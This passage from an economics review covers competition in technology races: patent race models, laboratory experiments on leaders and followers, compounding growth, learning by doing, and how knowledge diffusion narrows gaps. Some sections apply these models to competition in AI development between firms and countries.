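
Here *V* is the value of the new patent, *z* is the firm's research spending, *h* is the resulting hazard rate, *H* is the total hazard rate of all firms, *r* is the interest rate and *F* is the cost of entering the race. The only difference is π, the incumbent's current profit. When the incumbent does more research, *H* rises and π is expected to end sooner. Etro credits Jennifer Reinganum's 1983 work with the result that the incumbent then invests less than each challenger. If there are enough challengers, the incumbent stops research altogether, and every new generation of the product brings a new leader.

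Etro finds that the incumbent's behaviour reverses if anyone can enter the race and the incumbent can commit to a research budget before the challengers choose theirs, for example by building laboratories. Challengers keep entering until they expect no profit, and this fixes the total rate of discovery. If the incumbent does less research, others do more, so holding back no longer prolongs its current profits. It therefore invests more than any challenger.

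With a fixed number of challengers, committing first instead leads the incumbent to do even less research, because its challengers respond by slowing down too. A dominant firm's heavy research spending can therefore be a sign that entry is easy.

### Which way the gap tends to move

Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, modeled continuing competition between two firms. They found that the gap between them tends to move in the direction that raises their joint payoff, even though each firm pursues only its own interest.

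If a slightly wider gap would add 3 to the value of the leader's position and take 1 from the follower's, the leader is willing to spend up to 3 to widen the gap, and the follower up to 1 to prevent it. The leader therefore works harder, and the gap tends to move in the direction that gives the two a higher combined value. If widening the gap would instead add 1 to the leader's value and take 3 from the follower's, the follower would work harder. The efficiency effect follows the same logic, since a monopoly earns 10 and two competitors earn 6 between them. The staged patent race above does too, because the leader's next success would bring the joint payoff to 100, while the follower's would bring it to only 61.

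Joint payoffs depend on the cost of effort as well as on profits. If firms compete hard when they are level, their joint payoff there is low, and the gap between them tends to grow. For the same reason, they tend to move towards positions where they need to work less hard. Effort and the movement of the gap can also reinforce each other. In simulations, Budd and colleagues found that the follower may then work harder than the leader even when every other influence favours the leader. An industry's profits at each gap are therefore not always enough to predict how the gap will move.

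A widening gap doesn't prove that the leader is working harder, because a lead can also grow when neither firm can change how much it spends. This happens in Cabral's model of two research paths, described earlier, where the firms' total payoff is always the same. The leader tries to copy the follower because it would lose more by being caught than it would gain by extending its lead. The follower would gain more by catching up than it would lose by falling further behind, so it tries to take a different path, even if that path is less promising.

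Cabral notes that having only two competitors matters a good deal here. In a sailing race between two boats, the leader can cover its opponent by copying its course. With several opponents on different courses, the best strategy is much more complicated, and Cabral suspects the same is true of research.

In Hörner's endless race, a firm invests when it is far enough ahead to secure a durable lead. It also invests when it is behind, both to regain the lead and to stop its rival from getting out of reach. In the staged race, competition is fiercest when the firms are closest, but this is not generally true of the endless race. A leader that steps up its research may be trying to secure its lead, so the follower is not necessarily close.

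### How people behave in laboratory races

In real industries, it is hard to measure research effort or to know what caused a lead. In experiments, researchers can assign leads at random and record exactly what each side invests. But the participants are mostly students playing for small sums, so the results are better evidence about how people respond to being ahead or behind than about how firms respond.

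An early test, Zizzo's *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment* (2002), found only limited support for Harris and Vickers's model. Leaders did not invest more than followers, except perhaps when the followers were far behind. Investment mostly did not vary with the gap as the model predicts, and the race did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied competitors invested more near the end of the race, as predicted. But participants in general invested more as they progressed, so the result for ties may have had nothing to do with rivalry.

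In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) found a clearer difference between leaders and followers. They had 94 participants run 470 races in pairs. In each round, a player could buy one unit of knowledge for 0.2, two for 0.8, or none. If both players invested, each received an extra unit from the other's research. The first to reach 16 units won a prize of 20, which the players shared if they tied. In the long races at least one player started from zero, and in the short races at least one started from eight. Some players had a head start of two or four units.

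The predictions follow the same pattern as in Fudenberg and colleagues' model of hidden progress, including random choices when the gap is one unit.

| Position at the start of the round | Predicted purchase | Average in long races | Average in short races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Leader | 1 if at least two ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Follower | 0 if at least two behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

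Players invested most when level and least when behind, as the theory predicts. These differences mostly grew in the second half of the sessions, which suggests that players learned to act more as the theory predicts. But followers kept investing in races they should have abandoned, and leaders invested more than they needed to.

Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. Much of that advantage came from the rules, because progress involved no luck and a leader who matched the follower's purchases could not lose. In Zizzo's experiment, progress was uncertain, so a follower always had some chance of a lucky breakthrough. This may be one reason his followers were less discouraged.

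Kassab and Xie also describe a 2010 experiment on endless races by Yves Breitmoser and colleagues, which drew on Hörner's model among others. Participants responded less to changes in the race's conditions than the theory predicts. Their behaviour fitted well with a version of the theory in which people choose better options more often, but not always.

### When followers split into two groups

Average effort can hide very different reactions to falling behind. In *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, Klein and Schmutzler (2021) had 96 participants compete in pairs over two periods. In each period, players chose an effort between 0 and 55, and the computer added a random number to get their score. In one version, the player with the higher total score won a single prize of 300, so a first-period lead carried over. In the other, each period had its own prize of 150, and first-period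 scores didn't count toward the second prize.

With the single prize, an extra point of effort in the second period is equally likely to change the winner whether the leader or the follower makes it. In theory, both should therefore work equally hard, and less hard when the gap is wide. In practice, followers made about two points less effort on average than leaders who had made the same effort in the first period.

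Few followers chose an effort close to this average. About 24% chose zero and 23% chose the maximum of 55. Among followers who were further behind than the median, about 40% chose zero and slightly fewer than 20% chose the maximum. Among those closer to the leader, fewer than 10% chose zero and about 30% chose the maximum. The cap may have limited followers' effort more than leaders', since only 16% of leaders reached it. Without a cap, the average follower might therefore have been less discouraged.

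When each period had its own prize, the result reversed. Players who had lost the first period put in about six points more effort in the second than winners who had made the same initial effort, although both had the same chance of winning. Klein and Schmutzler call this a revenge effect. The result suggests that losing a round can motivate people as long as it doesn't put them at a disadvantage in the next one. The loser of one product generation may therefore work harder on the next if everyone starts from scratch than if the winner's earlier work still counts.

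### Changing what it is worth to be level

The rewards for being level or ahead also affect how hard each side works. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, tested this by varying how much two players earned when they were level. In each round, one of the pair could buy a chance of moving up one technological step. The player who was ahead earned 200 points a round, and the one behind earned nothing. Level players earned 100 each without competition and nothing under full competition, as if a price war had wiped out their profits. Players who were behind also received a free 30% chance of advancing, to represent copying.

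In the first of two experiments, with 86 participants, the computer randomly assigned the starting positions. Some games had an 80% chance of ending after each round, and others had a 10% chance. The table shows how full competition changed first-round investment compared with no competition.

| Starting position | Games likely to be short | Games likely to be long |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 28% more | 35% more |
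| Behind | 42% less | 20% less |

Level players invested more because getting ahead was now the only way to earn anything. Players who were behind invested less because catching up no longer brought any immediate income. Their investment fell less in long games, where they might catch up and later take the lead. The experiment does not show whether leaders or followers work harder, because players who were ahead could not invest.

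In the second experiment, 118 participants played games of 50 rounds and took turns to invest, regardless of who was ahead. Without competition, two players together earned 200 points a round before research costs, whether or not they were level. Under full competition, they earned 200 when one was ahead and nothing when they were level. Full competition reduced the share of level rounds by about ten percentage points, which fits the joint-payoff rule, although Aghion and colleagues did not design the experiment to test it. The leading player in each pair also finished with more advanced technology under full competition, averaging 13.5 steps instead of 11.7.

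### Taking risks to go faster

Competitors can also speed up by accepting more risk. Fernández Domingos and Han studied this choice in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), with 338 online participants playing in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end won a prize of 100.

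Unsafe choices increased the chance of a setback in which the winner would lose everything they had earned in the race. That chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who had chosen Unsafe in every round, and half that for a player who had chosen it in half the rounds.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses, and the data supported neither. Participants did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the strongest predictor was the rival's last move. In their fullest analysis, if the two players were level and a player had chosen Safe in the previous round, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by more than 80%.

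The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This estimate was only just significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first move (*p* = 0.113). When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with a larger lead making another Unsafe choice more likely.

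The finding agrees with the models in which followers gamble to catch up, but it still needs to be tested in a new experiment as a hypothesis stated in advance. Every participant in the original experiment had a rival and the same prize to win, so the results also cannot show how much less risk people would take without a race.

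## How progress that speeds up further progress widens a gap

A leader can widen its lead without working harder than its rival if each advance speeds up the next. Better instruments make later experiments quicker, for example, and a better product brings in money for more research. Whether this compounding widens a lead depends on how strongly a competitor's capability affects its rate of progress.

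### One growth law with three outcomes

A single equation covers both weak and strong feedback:

d*x*/d*t* = *kx*^*p*

Here *x* is a competitor's capability, and *k* is its efficiency, or how fast it advances from a given level. The exponent *p* sets the strength of the feedback. Doubling a competitor's capability multiplies its speed by 2 if *p* is 1, by about 1.4 if *p* is 0.5, and by about 2.8 if *p* is 1.5.

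When *p* is below 1, the ratio between two equally efficient competitors shrinks towards 1. For example, if *p* is 0.5, *k* is 1, and the leader starts at 4 and the follower at 1, they reach 121 and 100 after 18 units of time. The ratio falls from 4 to 1.21, although the absolute gap widens from 3 to 21.

The equation comes from research on self-copying molecules. In 2012, *The monetary growth order*, by the chemist von Kiedrowski and the biologist Szathmáry, applied it to money. Ordinary compound interest is the case *p* = 1, and at 5% it multiplies any sum by 148 in a century. With *p* = 0.95, one euro would still grow 87-fold over the same period, but a billion euros would grow only 5.5-fold.

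When *p* is 1, the ratio stays fixed, as it did for the two competitors that each doubled their performance every year. When *p* is above 1, the ratio grows without limit.

The exponent also determines whether a more efficient follower can make up for a late start.

| Feedback | Ratio between equally efficient competitors | Prospects of a more efficient follower |
|---|---|---|
| *p* below 1 | Shrinks towards 1 | Always overtakes, and the ratio then settles at a fixed level |
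| *p* = 1 | Stays fixed | Always overtakes, and then pulls away |
| *p* above 1 | Grows without limit | Overtakes only if its efficiency outweighs the head start |

With *p* = 1.5, a follower that starts 5% behind must be about 2.5% more efficient to overtake. If the leader starts with four times the follower's capability, the follower must be more than twice as efficient. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) similarly distinguishes efficiency from feedback in AI research, where higher baseline productivity can speed up progress without making improvements compound.

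### An enormous gap with an unchanged lag

Suppose two equally efficient competitors start at 1.05 and 1, with *p* = 1.5 and *k* = 1. Solving the equation gives the following levels.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 4 | 1.1 | 0.048 |
| 1.5 | 19.6 | 16 | 1.2 | 0.048 |
| 1.8 | 174 | 100 | 1.7 | 0.048 |
| 1.9 | 1,491 | 400 | 3.7 | 0.048 |
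| 1.95 | 1.2 million | 1,600 | 771 | 0.048 |

By time 1.95, a 5% lead has grown to 771 to 1. Yet the follower will reach 1.2 million only 0.048 time units after the leader does, exactly the same delay as at the start. If one time unit is ten years, the follower is just under six months behind throughout.

For any value of *p*, the lag stays constant because each competitor's speed depends only on its own capability, so the follower passes through every level as fast as the leader did. But the amount a competitor gains in six months grows, from 5% for the follower at the start to a factor of 771 near the end. Compounding alone can therefore make the capability gap very large without lengthening the leader's head start.

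The growth is explosive because each doubling takes 29% less time than the one before. The follower's first doubling takes 0.59 time units, and infinitely many doublings would take only two time units in total. Real growth slows down before then as resources run out. If progress stopped at a level of 10,000, the leader would reach it when the follower was at 860, and the follower would catch up 0.048 time units later.

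The size of the gap matters if the leader can use its capability against the follower before the follower develops the same capability. With a six-month lead, a firm with a vastly better product might sign up most of the customers on long contracts, and a country might disable its rival's laboratories. But if the leader needs a year to do this, the follower will have the same capability before the leader finishes. Gan likewise uses months of work, not points of capability, to measure the lead that would make a secret breakout decisive.

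The lag can also grow if the two competitors draw on the same limited resources. Kamimura and Kaneko (2017), in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*, describe this with two kinds of self-copying molecules in a tank. An outflow keeps the total constant by removing the same fraction of each kind.

Suppose *p* is 2 and the two kinds of molecule make up 60% and 40% of the total. Growth adds 0.6² = 0.36 to the first and 0.4² = 0.16 to the second per unit of time, or 0.52 altogether. To keep the total constant, the outflow has to remove 52% of each kind per unit of time, which takes 0.31 from the first and 0.21 from the second. The leader's share therefore grows at first by about five percentage points per unit of time, and the follower's shrinks until it disappears.

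Kamimura and Kaneko call this "survival of the first", because an established kind can keep out even a more efficient newcomer that starts small. When *p* is 1, the more efficient kind wins regardless of its starting share, and when *p* is below 1, both survive. Firms that compete for a fixed number of customers or specialists face a similar situation.

### Learning by doing

In manufacturing, progress often compounds through learning by doing, in which a firm's unit cost falls as it gains production experience. If each doubling of total output cuts unit cost by 20%, a firm that makes its first unit for 100 will make its eighth for about 51 and its sixteenth for about 41.

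Learning widens a lead only if the firm with lower costs sells more because its costs are lower. If one firm has made 16 units and its rival 8, their costs differ by 10. If both then produce at the same pace, the difference shrinks to 0.03 by the time they have made 1,008 and 1,000 units.

*Learning-by-Doing, Market Structure and Industrial and Trade Policies* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1988) identifies conditions under which learning leads to monopoly and others under which competition persists. A small initial advantage threatens competition most when buyers care only about price. If one firm can make a product for 9.90 and its rival for 10, the first can take every sale by charging slightly less than 10. It then gains all the experience, and its 1% cost advantage keeps growing. The rival could sell at a loss to learn, but the leader has as much to gain from experience and can match the price.

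In a 1985 working paper of the same title, Dasgupta and Stiglitz consider a firm that could enter an established producer's market at any time for a small, unrecoverable cost. In their central example, the threat of entry has no effect on the established producer. A newcomer would have to compete on price with a more experienced firm, so even a small entry cost can keep it out.

Governments can try to change who gains experience. Dasgupta and Stiglitz find that protecting a domestic industry while it learns is sometimes worthwhile. But if foreign firms are likely to learn much better, subsidising imports may make more sense. Buying more from the foreign leader lowers its future costs, which benefits the importing country's buyers even as the gap widens.

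If buyers have different tastes, the follower keeps some customers and continues to learn. Cabral and Riordan (1994) study this case in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*. They define increasing dominance as the leading firm being more likely than its rival to win the next sale.

In a simplified version of their model, two firms compete for one buyer at a time, and a firm's unit cost falls from 10 to 4 after its first sale. Every buyer buys from one of the firms. Buyers' tastes are spread evenly, from those who would pay 10 more for the first firm's version to those who would pay 10 more for the second's. Once one firm has made a sale, the equilibrium prices depend on how much the firms value future profits.

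| | Firms ignore future profits | Firms value profits from the next sale at 90% of profits now |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's price | 16 | 14.0 |
| Follower's price | 18 | 14.6 |
| Leader's chance of the next sale | 60% | 53% |

When the firms ignore the future, the leader passes part of its cost advantage on to buyers and wins more often. When they look ahead, the follower cuts its price further than the leader does, because a sale would permanently lower the follower's costs, while the leader has nothing left to learn and gains only by delaying its rival. The leader is still more likely to win the next sale, but the follower catches up after about two more sales on average.

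Both firms would be better off if neither could learn. With the 90% valuation, a firm expects total profits worth 45 at the start of this contest, compared with 50 if costs stayed at 10. Competition to make the first sale drives the opening price down from 20 to 14.6, and once both firms have learned, price competition passes the whole cost saving on to buyers. Cabral and Riordan similarly prove that, in their own model, learning benefits society but reduces the firms' profits when a longer lead gives the leader a better chance of the next sale.

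Cabral and Riordan prove that when learning takes more than one sale, the leader is the favourite if firms care little enough or strongly enough about future profits, and that its chance then rises with the length of its lead. But they also construct examples in which a firm needs only two sales to learn everything and the leader isn't the favourite.

A leader has another reason to cut its price if the follower could avoid running costs by leaving the market. A low price then takes sales from the follower and may also drive it out before it has learned enough to compete. Cabral and Riordan present this as a theory of predatory pricing. If the follower leaves, a lead that would have closed after a few more sales can become permanent.

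### How forgetting can preserve a lead

Firms can also lose production know-how, just as they can lose research knowledge in Doraszelski's model. In *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (2010), David Besanko, Ulrich Doraszelski and colleagues added this loss to a model of price competition in which each sale adds a unit of know-how. In every period, a firm may lose a unit. The chance of a loss rises with the amount of know-how the firm has, so the leader is more likely to lose some, which seems to favour the follower.

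The outcome depends on how the firms divide the sales. Suppose there is one sale per period, which adds one unit to the winner's know-how, and a firm with *n* units loses one unit with probability 1 − 0.95^*n*. If each firm wins half the sales, both settle at around 13 or 14 units, even if one starts far ahead. If one firm wins nine sales out of ten, it settles at around 45 units and its rival at around two.

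If firms forget what they have learned, a leader can keep its rival inexperienced by taking most of the sales. Without forgetting, even a firm that won one sale in ten would eventually finish learning. Forgetting therefore makes each sale more valuable, so firms may price more aggressively, and the resulting price war can leave one of them dominant for a long time. If know-how disappears very quickly, however, neither firm can gain much of an advantage.

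Besanko and colleagues also found that the same rates of learning and forgetting can support more than one equilibrium. Two industries with identical technology and demand may therefore develop differently because the firms in one expect a fight for dominance and set their prices accordingly.

### When profits pay for more research

A leader can also use its higher profits to pay for research. In the example where firms ignore the future, the leader earns an average of 7.2 per buyer and the follower 3.2. If each spends all its profit on research, and quadrupling a budget doubles the speed of progress, the leader advances 1.5 times as fast as the follower.

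This produces accelerating growth only if profits rise steeply enough with capability to overcome the diminishing returns to research. In the growth law, *p* is then the product of two exponents, one for how profits rise with capability and one for how progress rises with spending. If quadrupling the budget only doubles the speed of progress, the second exponent is 0.5, so *p* exceeds 1 only if doubling capability more than quadruples profits. That could happen where a slightly better product wins most of a market, but it is less likely where buyers have strong preferences for different products.

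A follower can fund research with outside money as well as its own profits. In the example, investors could raise its research budget to the leader's by adding 4 per buyer. Reinvested profits therefore widen a lead mainly when outside money is scarce or expensive. It often is for research, because investors find it hard to judge a project's prospects, and a failed project leaves little they can sell. The leader may also choose not to reinvest, particularly if profits from new products would replace those it already earns.

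Money is less useful when a firm cannot quickly buy what it needs. A specialised factory may take years to build, and a sudden rise in research budgets may mostly raise the salaries of the few people with the right skills. This slows a rich leader, but it can also hurt the follower. Suppose suppliers can make only 100 machines a year and sell them to the highest bidders. If the leader spends 7.2 and the follower 3.2, the leader gets about 69 machines and the follower about 31. If both double their spending, only the price changes. If the leader alone doubles its spending, it gets about 82 and the follower about 18.

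*Decisive Economic Advantage*, which summarizes simulations of competition between two blocs, calls the AI version of this process a "hardware moat". Income from AI pays for computing hardware, which allows better models and wider use, and these bring in more income. The leader reached a hundredfold and still widening income advantage in between 40% and 60% of the 4,000 simulations. In 82 of them, it did so through economic accumulation alone, almost always by way of a hardware moat, and these 82 took a median of about 14.5 years. In the rest of the simulations that reached this threshold, AI progress also sped up further AI progress.

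These percentages depend on which combinations of assumptions went into the model, so they are not probabilities. It matters more that the process is slow, which gives the follower time to respond. When the follower acted to slow the leader's research and restrict its expansion, it prevented this outcome in more than 90% of the accumulation cases, even if it waited until the leader had five times its income.

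Followers can also combine their resources. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of an economy that produces a quarter of world output and could not outgrow the other three quarters if they traded with one another. Under the growth law with *p* = 1.5, a leader at 2 pulls away from three separate followers at 1 each, but if the followers combine into a single competitor at 3, they pull away from the leader.

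Specialised inputs make it even harder for a leader to do without other countries. Any country that tried to make advanced computer chips entirely by itself would lose a lot of productivity in the short term. Forethought argues that a country with more than half of world output might accept such a loss, since it could remain ahead if cutting off trade hurt everyone equally. A leader with a smaller share would need allies and have to share some of the gains with them.

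## How knowledge passing from leader to follower narrows a gap

A follower does not have to make every discovery itself, because much of what the leader learns eventually reaches its rivals. This diffusion can keep a follower close behind a leader that does several times as much research. It cannot by itself put the follower ahead, because there is nothing left to copy once the two are level.

Followers can learn from a leader's published research. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google, as Lawfare recounts. Followers also take the leader's products apart, hire the engineers who made them, talk to the same suppliers or steal the plans. Sometimes they can learn just by using a product. Go players study the games of programs that beat them, and some developers train AI models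 on the outputs of stronger ones.

Some leaders hand over knowledge deliberately. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) collects accounts of how Japanese chipmakers gained their knowledge. In the 1960s and 1970s, large American firms that could not invest directly in Japan licensed their technology to Japanese firms instead. The state-owned telephone company NTT later passed chip designs and production methods to other Japanese firms at little cost.

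### Why following is often cheaper than leading

A pioneer pays for its failed attempts, and it doesn't know whether any attempt will succeed. Suppose there are ten possible ways to build a device, each costs 1 to test, and the pioneer thinks there is an even chance that exactly one works. If it tests them one by one until it succeeds or runs out, it will spend 7.75 on average for an even chance of success. The search is worthwhile only if the device is worth more than 15.5.

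A follower that starts after the pioneer has succeeded can expect to spend less. How much less depends on what it finds out.

| What the follower knows | Average cost of finding the method |
|---|---|
| One of the ten ways works | 5.5 |
| One of the ten works, and five particular ones do not | 3 |
| Which one works | 1 |

Even if the pioneer reveals only that it succeeded, the value needed to justify a search drops from 15.5 to 5.5. A success can therefore attract rivals who had considered the project too speculative, as long as second place is still worth something.

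### A gap that settles

Gan describes the effect of diffusion on a lead with a single equation:

d*G*/d*t* = *v* − *a* − δ*G*

Here *G* is the capability gap, *v* is the leader's speed, and *a* is how fast the follower advances through its own research. The diffusion rate δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. The follower gains more from diffusion each month when the gap is wider, because it has more to learn.

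Suppose we measure capability in units of what the leader achieves in a month, so that the leader's speed *v* is 1. The follower's own research moves it forward by 0.2 a month, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the gap each month. If the gap is 6, diffusion adds 0.8 to the follower's speed, matching the leader's speed of 1. If the gap is 12, the follower moves at 1.8 and gains on the leader. If the gap is 2, it moves at less than 0.5 and falls further behind.

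The gap stops changing when d*G*/d*t* is zero, which gives the resting gap:

*G*\* = (*v* − *a*)/δ = (1 − 0.2)/0.133 = 6

| Months | Gap that starts at 2 | Gap that starts at 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| 12 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| 24 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

A lead can therefore settle at a constant size instead of growing without limit or vanishing. In this example, the follower does its own research only a fifth as fast as the leader, yet it stays six months behind indefinitely. The starting gap has no lasting effect, because about half of any difference from six months disappears every five months. An early accident thus matters much less than in a race where small leads compound.

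The leader can widen the gap by working faster, but this increases its lead in time only slightly. If it doubles its speed to 2, the resting gap grows from 6 to 13.5, which is 6.75 months of progress at the new speed. However fast the leader moves, its lead in time cannot settle above 1/δ, or 7.5 months. If the leader's speed doubled every year, the gap would eventually double every year too, but the lead in time would settle at a little over six months.

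Even with diffusion, a gap can keep growing if being ahead also speeds up the leader. Suppose each unit of the gap adds 0.05 to the leader's speed, perhaps because a better product brings in more money for research. The gap then settles at 9.6 instead of 6. If each unit adds more than 0.133, the gap never settles, because widening it helps the leader more than the follower. *Decisive Economic Advantage* reports a similar pattern in its simulations, where diffusion and slow investment can dampen an early lead, but a modest lead becomes extreme once the feedback passes a critical threshold.

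### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lag

If the leader stops, *v* falls to zero and the follower starts to close the gap. The table shows how the follower slows down as less is left to copy.

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap | Follower's speed | Share of progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 55% |
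| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 34% |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 1% |

The follower covers more than two thirds of the distance in the first six months and needs another six for the rest. Its speed is *a* + δ*G*, so as the gap closes, its speed decays at the rate δ, from *a* + δ*G*₀ at the start to *a* when it draws level. The time this takes is the catch-up time:

*T*\* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δ*G*₀/*a*)

With the numbers above, this is 7.5 × ln 5, or about 12 months.

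Gan used the formula in the opposite direction. He started with a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time and worked out how much of the follower's progress must come from diffusion. If *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops, and the follower was keeping pace until then, then

catch-up time / lag = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

A ratio of 2 requires *u* to be about 3.9, so diffusion supplied 3.9/4.9 of the follower's progress, or about 80%.

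The 80% figure is only as reliable as the two numbers used to calculate it, which are judgements rather than measurements. Gan took them from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for regulating American AI development. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lag would give a share of 94%, and an eight-month lag would give 58%.

A follower's reliance on diffusion can matter as much as its distance from the leader. In Gan's full model, computing power grows and research becomes more productive as capability rises. A follower that is six months behind and gets 81% of its progress from diffusion needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped advancing. A follower with the same lag and current speed that relies entirely on its own research needs six months. Observers who know only the lag and current speed cannot tell the two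 followers apart.

Gan also compares two ways to lengthen the catch-up time. If the follower starts six months behind and would otherwise catch up in 12 months, cutting either its own research or diffusion by 10% adds about 0.6 months. Cutting diffusion slows the follower mainly at the beginning, when it has the most to copy, while cutting its research slows it mainly near the end.

### When a slowed leader loses its lead

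A leader that slows down instead of stopping may or may not lose its lead. The table uses the same follower as before and starts from a gap of 6.

| Leader's new speed | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | Stays at 6 |
| 0.5 | Shrinks towards 2.25 |
| 0.2 | Shrinks towards zero but never reaches it |
| 0.1 | Reaches zero after about 16 months |
| 0 | Reaches zero after about 12 months |

The follower can pass the leader only if the leader's progress falls below 0.2, the speed of the follower's own research, because diffusion almost stops just before the two draw level. If the leader slows to 0.5, the gap settles at 2.25. If the leader then stopped, the follower would catch up in about seven months, instead of the 12 it would have needed before the slowdown.

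In Gan's full model, the leader initially devotes half its computing power to making its AI systems more capable, but it could cut this to about 0.9% and still keep its lead. The figure is so low because Gan assumes the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed, and that quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the pace of research. In one scenario, the leader cuts the share to 0.5%, and the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

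Even then, the follower may not finish first. Gan considers a leader that pauses for 36 months while the follower continues at full speed. The follower passes the leader after 12 months, but then has nobody to copy and must rely on its own slow research. When the leader restarts, it has much more computing power than before the pause, and it reaches the model's most advanced level first, in month 39.6. In reality, the leader could also gain by copying the follower while it was behind.

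### What imitation costs

The economist Edwin Mansfield, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, studied 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, legally imitating a product cost 65% as much as developing the original and took 70% as long (summarised in Mansfield 1984, in *R&D and Innovation*). The costs included factories and marketing as well as research.

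At these averages, if the original cost 100 and took five years, an imitator would spend 65 and take three and a half years. An imitator that starts work when the original goes on sale is therefore three and a half years behind. It can narrow the gap only by starting earlier, using rumours, publications or its own research.

The ratio of imitation cost to original cost varied a good deal between products, partly depending on how much of the original cost had gone into research. This makes sense if an imitator can skip much of the research but still has to build a factory. Industries where imitation was cheap and easy also tended to be less dominated by a few large firms, a relationship Mansfield describes as surprisingly close. This fits the idea that leads erode as knowledge spreads, although these industries may also differ from others in other ways.

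### Learning from a rival's production

Irwin and Klenow estimated how much knowledge spread among makers of DRAM, the chips computers use as working memory. They used quarterly data from 1974 to 1992 on 32 firms and seven generations of chips. Unit costs fell by about 20% each time a firm's experience doubled. Each chip a rival made added about 30% as much to a firm's experience as a chip the firm made itself.

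Suppose the industry has made 100 million chips, of which the leader made 30 million and a small follower 10 million. If firms learned only from their own production, the leader would have three times the follower's experience, and the follower's unit costs would be 42% higher. If firms also learn 30% as much from each chip their rivals make as from each of their own, the leader has the experience of making 30 + 0.3 × 70 = 51 million chips and the follower 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37 million. The follower's unit costs are then only 11% higher, even though the leader learns from its rivals too.

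Chipmaking knowledge spread between countries about as easily as between firms in the same country, so a government that subsidised its own chipmakers to help them learn also helped their foreign rivals.

These estimates depend on several assumptions. Irwin and Klenow had no data on firms' costs, so they used a model of competition to infer costs from prices and market shares. When they used a more general version of their method, they could not measure the spillovers precisely. They also could not tell how the knowledge passed between firms, and some of it may have been part of a paid exchange, such as a joint venture.

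Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found a similar pattern for EPROMs, a type of memory chip that keeps its data without power. Firms learned significantly from rivals at home and abroad, but mostly from their own production. The two studies differ on whether experience carries over to the next generation of chips. Gruber found that it generally did for EPROMs. Irwin and Klenow found only weak effects for DRAMs, in two of the seven generations, so a lead in one generation was of little help in the next.

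None of this work yields a diffusion rate usable in Gan's equation. Mansfield compared the costs of whole projects, and the chip studies measured learning from production once a product was on sale. Diffusion may be much slower for a technology that the leader keeps inside its laboratory.

### What the follower needs in order to learn

The gap equation implies that a follower that did no research would still settle only 7.5 months behind. This is implausible, because understanding and using others' discoveries takes expertise. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that a firm has to invest in this ability, now known as absorptive capacity, before it can benefit from a rival's knowledge.

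Kassab and Xie built knowledge diffusion into their laboratory race, so followers who gave up lost the benefit of diffusion as well as their own progress. Players also invested more after a round in which they received a free unit of knowledge from their rival's research. But because both players received one, diffusion in this experiment sped up the race without narrowing the gap. Diffusion narrows the gap only if the follower gains more from the leader than the leader gains from the follower.

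A country or firm can lack absorptive capacity even when it has the leader's product. Modern weapons, for example, can take many years to copy from a captured one, because the design does not show how to make the materials or run the factory.

### How leaders slow diffusion

A leader can try to keep its knowledge secret or ask a court to stop others from using it. Secrecy protects methods of production better than products, which anyone can buy and inspect. Mansfield found that American firms were more reluctant to send new processes abroad than new products, because illegal copying of a process would be harder to detect. In 1974, seven major chemical firms expected foreign subsidiaries to be the main channel for using 72% of their entirely new products abroad, but only 17% of their entirely new processes. For the other 83%, they planned to export goods instead.

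Patents slowed imitation less than one might expect. Mansfield gives estimates for 33 new products. A patent raised the cost of imitating 23 of them by less than 20%, though it at least doubled the cost for six. The effect was larger for drugs than in other industries. Competitors imitated about 60% of the patented innovations in the sample within four years.

Patents can still matter by encouraging the leader to innovate. The firms said they would not have introduced about half of the patented innovations without protection, but most of these were drugs. Outside the drug industry, the figure was less than a quarter. Where imitation does discourage the leader, diffusion narrows the gap partly by slowing the leader.

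### When copying becomes harder with distance

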